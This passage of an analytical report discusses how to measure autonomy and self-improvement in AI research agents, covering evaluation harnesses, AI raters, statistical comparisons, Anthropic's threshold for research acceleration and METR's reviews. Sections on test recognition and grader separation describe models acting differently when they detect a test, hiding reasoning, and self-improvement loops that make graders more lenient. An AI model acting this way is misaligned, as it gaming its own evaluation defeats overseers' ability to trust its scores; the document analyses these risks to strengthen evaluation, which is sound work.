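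Sol would probably have gained from a better harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because a model that loses its reasoning after every action has to work out the game again.

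If a self-improving agent builds itself a better memory, that counts as an improvement, but not if the evaluator installed it. Each version should therefore run with the scaffold it produced, while the time limit, computing budget, internet access, number of attempts and everything else the agent doesn't control stay the same. Testing the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds would also show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

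The test set-up can also introduce errors. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety first reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 on its own set-up and documented the hardware it used. An evaluator who can't reproduce a known score should find out why before testing anything new.

### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than in real use. It might check its output more carefully or ask fewer questions. Its test results would then be a poor guide to how much supervision it needs.

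In September 2025, OpenAI described an experimental training run in which the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run is more than a year old and involved one model, so the figures don't show how common this is in current systems. But they do show that a model's awareness of being tested can change during training, which matters when comparing versions. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks to standard when it believes it is in a test and 60% when it doesn't. If the share of runs in which it believes this rises from 2% to 20.6%, its score rises from 60.4% to 64.1%, even though it hasn't improved at either kind of run.

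Mentions are an imperfect measure of awareness. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, or mention tests more often because it writes more about everything. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR questioned the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR didn't think the claim covered simple reasoning, such as a thought about being evaluated. A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware.

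The best check is to compare test results with results from ordinary work. A company can draw test tasks from its real work records and later have people examine a random sample of what the agent did in normal use. If a new version scores 10 points higher on the tests but does no better in the sample, the tests have probably become less representative of that work. The evaluator can also report success separately for runs with and without a mention of testing. That comparison isn't an experiment, though, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the easiest.

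### Keeping the evaluator outside the loop

An agent that improves itself could also affect its score by helping to write or grade its own test. A self-improvement loop keeps whatever changes raise the score. If the loop can edit the grader, making the grader more lenient will raise the score just as improving the agent would, and such a change may be much easier to find. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the agent may change its prompts, tools, memory and code, but a separate entity has to own the evaluation.

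A-Evolve-Training shows why. Without an outside leaderboard, its record internal scores would have looked like steady progress.

If the outside evaluator is a person, their evaluation counts as human involvement. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* reports that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Counting only the rules that EURISKO wrote would greatly overstate its autonomy.

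Some recent systems keep the evaluator separate from the agent. In Hyperagents, the agents could rewrite the code that creates new agents but not the code that scored them. HarnessOpt-Bench, also described in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, lets an agent edit its harness using feedback from development tasks, and a separate system then tests the result on hidden tasks. Even with a locked grader, a loop that receives the hidden score after every round can select changes that happen to suit those tasks. The evaluator should therefore run the hidden test rarely and keep the results from the agent.

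A test that stays fixed soon becomes too easy. Stanford HAI (2026) observes that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate within months. The investment platform Webull reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, was less confident than before that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

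According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, current systems fall short of real recursion mainly because their test is fixed. Under its definition, a recursive system also makes the test harder for later rounds, without being able to game it, and no public system does this yet. A claim about autonomy doesn't require meeting this definition, since people could write the harder test. But the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, whoever writes the test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this problem for AI benchmarks in general.

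Running the old system on the new test solves most of the problem of comparing scores across different tests. Suppose March's agent completed 60% of the old tasks, while June's agent completes 95% of them and 50% of a harder set. Comparing 60% with 50% makes June's agent look worse, and comparing 60% with 95% understates its gain because scores can't exceed 100%. If March's agent completes 15% of the harder set, the evaluator can fairly compare 15% with 50%, and can use the harder set for the next version too.

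### An AI rater that grows more lenient

Tests with automatic scoring cover only part of the work, so companies also use AI raters. Separate Claude raters assigned the automation levels behind Anthropic's figure of 26% of research at AL4, where AI leads. Two error rates determine how far a figure like this can be from the truth. Sensitivity is the share of real AL4 work that the rater marks as AL4. Specificity is the share of other work that it correctly marks as something else. If the true share of AL4 work is p, then

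observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The second term is work that the rater wrongly promotes to AL4. Solving for p gives

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed share of 26% and an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the true share depends a lot on specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25 / 0.89 | 28% |
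| 95% | 0.21 / 0.85 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.16 / 0.80 | 20% |

Anthropic's figure for AL4 work in February was under 1%. A rater with 90% specificity would have marked about 10% of the work as AL4 even if none of it was. If the rater's error rates never changed, its specificity must therefore be above 99%, and the true share of AL4 work in August would be about 28% or 29%.

But the error rates may have changed. If the rater's specificity was 99.5% in February and 90% in August, the February reading is still possible and the true share in August is 20%. For leniency to explain the whole rise, specificity would have had to fall to about 74%, meaning that the rater wrongly rated about a quarter of the other work as AL4. That seems unlikely, which is a reason to believe much of the rise is real.

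A company might change the measure by switching to a new rater model or rewriting the rater's instructions. Using the same model and instructions to rate every month's records would prevent both. The records could still change, for instance if agents began to write fuller accounts of their own contributions.

Specificity can also fall when the rater's habits stay the same, because a rater is more likely to mistake AL3 work for AL4 than to mistake AL1 work for it. Suppose a rater marks 12% of AL3 work as AL4 and never makes that mistake with lower levels. If 5% of the work in February was at AL3 and none at AL4, the rater would report 0.6% at AL4. By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At 90%, the same rater would report 26% at AL4 when the true share was just under 20%. This explanation requires that less than about 8% of the work was at AL3 in February, since a larger share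 would have pushed that month's reading above 1%. Even so, ruling out a constant specificity of 90% doesn't show that the rater's habits changed.

The evaluator therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each period. Overall agreement with the truth isn't enough, because if about 1% of February's work was really at AL4, a rater that never used AL4 could still have been right about the other 99%.

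Adding more AI raters helps less than one might hope, because different models tend to make similar mistakes, and models used as judges tend to favour models like themselves. A sample rated by people is more informative. Suppose people re-rate 100 August tasks that Claude put at AL4 and 300 that it didn't. They agree with 70 of the 100, and they put 12 of the 300 at AL4. The corrected share is

0.26 × 70% + 0.74 × 4% = 21%

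with a 95% interval of about 18% to 24%. This treats the human ratings as correct. Some tasks may reasonably fit two levels, so raters should be able to mark both, and the company can then report the share under the stricter and the more generous reading.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

The evaluator must prepare for most of these checks before the new version exists. To compare March's agent with June's, the evaluator could prepare as follows.

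1. Set aside anchor tasks, a private collection that stays the same from one comparison to the next. Neither agent nor its improvement process may see them or receive scores on them during development. Add harder tasks before the newest agent solves nearly all of the old ones.
2. State the smallest detectable change in advance, along with the quality standard, the permitted help, the treatment of cheating and the test conditions.
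3. Keep March's agent in working order, including its weights, scaffold and settings, and run it again with June's test software.
4. Have people re-rate a sample of work from both months in random order, without knowing the month, the version of the agent or the AI rater's answer.

The smallest detectable change is usually larger than people expect. If both agents attempt the same 300 tasks, and their results differ on about a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is

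√(0.2 / 300) ≈ 2.6 points

With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, or about 7 points here. For METR's time horizons, the equivalent is a ratio. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a successor's estimate were equally uncertain and the two models' errors were independent, the successor's horizon would have to be about 13 times as long for a test to detect the gain reliably. If both models attempted the same tasks and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, a little over twice as long would be enough.

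Say March's agent completed 50% of the anchor tasks unaided in March, and June's agent completes 62%. The 12-point gain is well above 7 points, the smallest gain that 300 tasks can reliably detect. The evaluator runs March's agent again with June's software, and it completes 56%. Half of the apparent gain came from the software, and the remaining 6 points are below the 7-point limit. The company can report an estimated gain of 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11, but it shouldn't report a gain of 12.

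That interval excludes zero, so it is still some evidence of improvement. The limit of 7 points is the smallest true gain the test could reliably detect, but a smaller one will sometimes reach significance by luck. When it does, the estimate tends to be too high, because only the luckier results reach significance. Repeating the comparison on new tasks would show whether the gain appears again. If the company had set the limit after seeing the results, it could have picked 5 points and announced a success.

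Sometimes the old agent no longer runs, perhaps because a service it depended on has shut down. People can still re-rate its saved work by June's standard, which corrects for a more lenient rater. But they can't find out how it would have done with June's software, so part of the 12 points might still come from the change in conditions.

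## Having the result checked by outsiders against agreed criteria

A company that reports a gain of 6 points, with accurate error bars, hasn't said whether 6 points is enough. If it picks the criterion after seeing the result, it can usually find one that gives the verdict it wants. For instance, a speed-up of 1.9 times can be described as "less than double", "nearly double" or "well above 1.5". An outside reviewer can check the 1.9 figure, but can check the verdict only if the company fixed the criterion beforehand, in enough detail that two people would apply it the same way.

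Anthropic did fix a criterion beforehand, but it left enough open for people to disagree about whether the company had met it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The criterion is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous. SiliconANGLE quotes the company's August 2026 risk report as placing the threshold at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". At that pace, AI would be helping Anthropic make what used to be two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

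Anthropic's August report covered February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. Publicly, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 in that version and considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 "seems plausible".

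METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". This criticism is fair, since 1.1 is also less than 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as later writing that the threshold looks to have been crossed already. She based this on Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' separate assessment of the company's acceleration.

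Anthropic and METR therefore had almost the same number but disagreed about how to report it. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure is roughly as likely as not to be above 2. If the August estimate was equally uncertain, Anthropic would have needed a measurement about 20 times as precise to tell 1.97 from 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of them fit the data about equally well.

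The quoted wording gives a number but no rule for handling an uncertain estimate. A strict rule would count the threshold as crossed only when the whole 95% interval is above 2. With uncertainty like METR's, that would require an estimate of about 2.7. A cautious rule would count it as crossed unless the whole interval is below 2, so an estimate of about 1.5 would be enough. The two rules give opposite results for any estimate between those figures. The cautious rule suits a threshold meant as an early warning, because security measures take time to build.

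The wording also doesn't specify which pace to measure. The table shows several readings applied to the evidence available by November. The third row uses the purely illustrative assumption that AI was already speeding up research by 10% during METR's reference period of March 2024 to October 2025.

| Reading of the threshold | Speed-up | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| All progress, compared with the reference period | 1.9 | Not quite |
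| Only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, at METR's estimate of 80% | 1.7 | No |
| All progress, compared with research without AI help | 2.1 | Yes |
| All progress, treating Claude Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 | No |
| Progress that Anthropic expects from future models | Not stated | Yes, according to Anthropic |

The fourth row comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. As Rodriguez explains, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain in ability.

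Anthropic used the last row. In early November, the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in a further amendment that the company had met it. The stated basis, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what Anthropic had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the model's documentation and the later amendment can both be right, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

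Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy covers both observed and anticipated doublings, which makes sense for an early warning. But if the policy already read that way in August, the answer "not yet" addressed only whether a doubling had been observed, not whether the company anticipated one. A company that measures 1.97 and expects stronger models soon has some reason to anticipate reaching 2.

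Outsiders can check a company's expectation about future models only once those models exist, and only if the company wrote the expectation down. Anthropic could make its forecast testable by stating how many index points it expects to gain by a given date, and what pace would show that the forecast was wrong.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that companies apply such thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a laboratory will change or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will act as if the threshold had been crossed if the model is obviously risky but technically below it. Anthropic's November determination is closer to the second case. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing "should not count", and this seems right for anyone who wants to use thresholds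 as evidence. If a company adjusts each verdict to fit its overall impression of the risk, readers learn about that impression but little about the measurement.

### A sound conclusion from poor evidence

METR's May review of the February risk report shows a different failure. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any domain. METR agreed but judged the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this", and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence to consider.

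Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey described earlier, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether the model could do their job and reports that all 16 said no. Even if they all really did say no, and were a random sample, up to about 17% of the whole staff might say yes. If one of the 16 left the question blank and would have said yes, the limit rises to about 26%. The miscount makes the result look more certain than it is, but most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample.

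METR's objection to the argument itself matters more for the choice of criterion. The February report's criterion was whether a model could automate research. METR replied that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. By November, METR was reporting that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, mainly because AI was assisting people, a change that a check for full automation alone would have missed.

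METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, namely METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key domain. The absence of public reports carries some weight because the model had been released and many outsiders could have noticed, but it would carry almost none for a model the company had not released.

The review also had a narrow scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report, and hence the review, doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR wrote two versions, one on the report as it stood on 27 April and one that accounted for revisions it expected Anthropic to make. Publishing both lets readers see what a company changed after an outside review.

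### What would show that a company had crossed its threshold?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own thresholds in documents that they revise, so the dates matter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

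The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies when AI can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

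| Threshold | What it refers to | What would show it crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the pace doubles | Acceleration | An index that rises twice as fast as before AI helped, with evidence that AI is the cause, or a forecast of this |
| OpenAI High: an engineer for every researcher | Assistance | A trial in which researchers with the model achieve as much as researchers with a hired engineer |
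| OpenAI Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Capability, and autonomy if the agent gets no help | An agent that outperforms leading scientists on new research problems |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time | Acceleration | Equivalent progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind: substantially faster progress | Acceleration | A faster pace caused by AI, once the company puts a number on "substantially" |
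| Google DeepMind: a team's work automated | Autonomy | An agent that does a real team's work for months without help, to the same standard and at similar cost |

The automation level is the closest of these to autonomy as defined here, because it requires AI to do all of a specified piece of work, with no part left to people. But "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI can replace at least one team or that it can replace whichever team one picks. An agent that could do all the work of a data-cleaning team would meet the first reading, but the second would also require it to replace the people who choose research directions.

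Whether a laboratory crosses a threshold can depend on whether the threshold measures acceleration or autonomy. At one imaginary laboratory, models improve 2.2 times as fast as they did before AI helped, but people start, steer and check every project. That laboratory crosses Anthropic's threshold for acceleration but no threshold for autonomy. At another, agents have fully taken over from one research team and work without people, but models improve no faster than before AI helped. That laboratory may cross Google DeepMind's automation level, but it would cross no threshold for acceleration.

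Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold is therefore not a claim that Claude has become more autonomous. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomy, which a model would meet if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. An evaluator could test that by giving an agent the assignments of real new hires and counting how many it completes to standard without help.

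Comparing companies by their thresholds would also mislead. A doubled pace is enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's second sign of Critical requires five times the 2024 pace. Two companies progressing equally fast could truthfully give opposite answers when asked whether their AI had passed its self-improvement threshold.

### What readers have to take on trust

Even with a precise criterion, outsiders would still depend on evidence that the company controls. For its acceleration assessment, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. According to Mowshowitz, METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

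Anthropic also withheld information from METR in a small number of cases, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Brinsa adds that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore study the scores Anthropic gave it, but it couldn't rerun the tests.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the company's two reasons for the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

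The safety argument has some merit, because if METR is right that AI-driven research has doubled Anthropic's pace, a description of how it did so would be valuable to competitors. But the argument is stronger for withholding methods than for withholding results. For example, publishing the estimated share of the speed-up in each area of research would help competitors less than publishing the techniques, although it could still show them where to look. The commercial reason applies to almost anything a company knows, so outsiders can't use it to predict what the company will withhold next time.

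METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it. METR objects that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have weighed ambiguous evidence well, which is harder than trusting it to have copied a number correctly.

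The debate over Ord's 1.4 shows how redaction limits outside criticism. His objection concerns the index scores, which anyone can examine. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion and were only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Rodriguez adds that METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord can't answer evidence he isn't allowed to see. An exchange like this can weaken the public argument without changing the conclusion, and readers can't tell whether the conclusion should change.

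The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test METR's finding that progress had accelerated. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced, which makes the acceleration more credible. But public scores can't confirm METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its finding that training compute wasn't the cause, or its view that no bottleneck is likely to stop further progress within a year. For these, readers depend on METR's judgement and on Anthropic having supplied accurate and representative records.

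Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report assessed a different risk, the danger from misaligned agents inside the companies, and the causes of a research speed-up may be unusually sensitive.

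Anthropic could reduce the reliance on one team without publishing its secrets by giving a second group the same evidence and having both groups fix their estimates before comparing them. If one put the acceleration at 1.3 and the other at 2.5, readers would learn how much the answer depends on who is judging. Mowshowitz favours a stronger remedy, suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which the US Congress would subpoena the information.

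McCandlish also promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering how fast it was progressing, where it stood in relation to its policy, and new safety measures. It is unclear whether that report has come out. The filing of 10 November stated where the company stood in relation to the threshold, but Rodriguez writes that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. A useful report would include the estimate behind the determination, the uncertainty in that estimate, and how Anthropic interpreted the threshold.

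### Making the criteria common

METR has tried to standardise the questions. In October 2026, separately from its work at Anthropic, it published a list of high-level questions about the acceleration of AI research. It thinks the public needs the answers to judge the risk of losing control of frontier AI. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR reports how the evidence changed its views on these questions, including how fast capabilities are advancing. If every company had to answer the same questions, readers could at least see which ones each company avoided.

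However, asking the same questions about each company doesn't ensure that autonomy is measured the same way. METR's public answer that AI mostly assists people at Anthropic is based on what the company's staff told it. Another company's staff might call the same arrangement autonomous. To compare the two companies, METR would have to add a measure, such as the share of a fixed set of research tasks that agents complete to the required standard without human intervention.

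Feng and colleagues rate agents' autonomy by the role left to the user, and propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to justify that level, and could use an assisted evaluation as evidence. The certifying body would need to set the tasks, the success threshold and the rules for the helper, or developers could obtain a higher level by choosing an easier test.

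A certificate of this kind applies to a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and operating environment. This suits a product that changes twice a year, but a self-improving agent could change its prompts or tools within an hour of certification, and the certificate would no longer apply. The certifying body could require a new test after every change, which might make continuous self-improvement impractical. It could instead certify the limits within which the agent may change itself, but then it would have to test the improver as well as the agent.

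Embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within a company, could see a new model when staff begin to use it. This matters because, as Brinsa points out, an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. With enough authority, the evaluators could also withhold human help from a random sample of tasks to measure how much of that help the agent needs.

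Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will adopt embedded evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps in its plan to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. Embedding gives evaluators access but doesn't settle what they should measure. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this arrangement, although he cites the assessment to show why embedded evaluators are useful. The embedded evaluators' findings would face the same difficulty as METR's if the company could redact the evidence for them.

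Audit duties, such as those of Illinois SB 315, require a company to have a reviewer instead of letting it choose whether to invite one. What an audit can establish about autonomy depends on what the law tells the auditor to check. A law could require a stated measure, such as the rate of unaided success on tasks that the auditor selects, with the old and new systems tested under the same conditions. If it instead requires the auditor to check that a company follows its own safety framework, the company's thresholds become the criteria. An auditor at the first imaginary laboratory could then confirm that it had handled its doubled pace of progress as its framework requires, without asking how much of the work its AI does alone.
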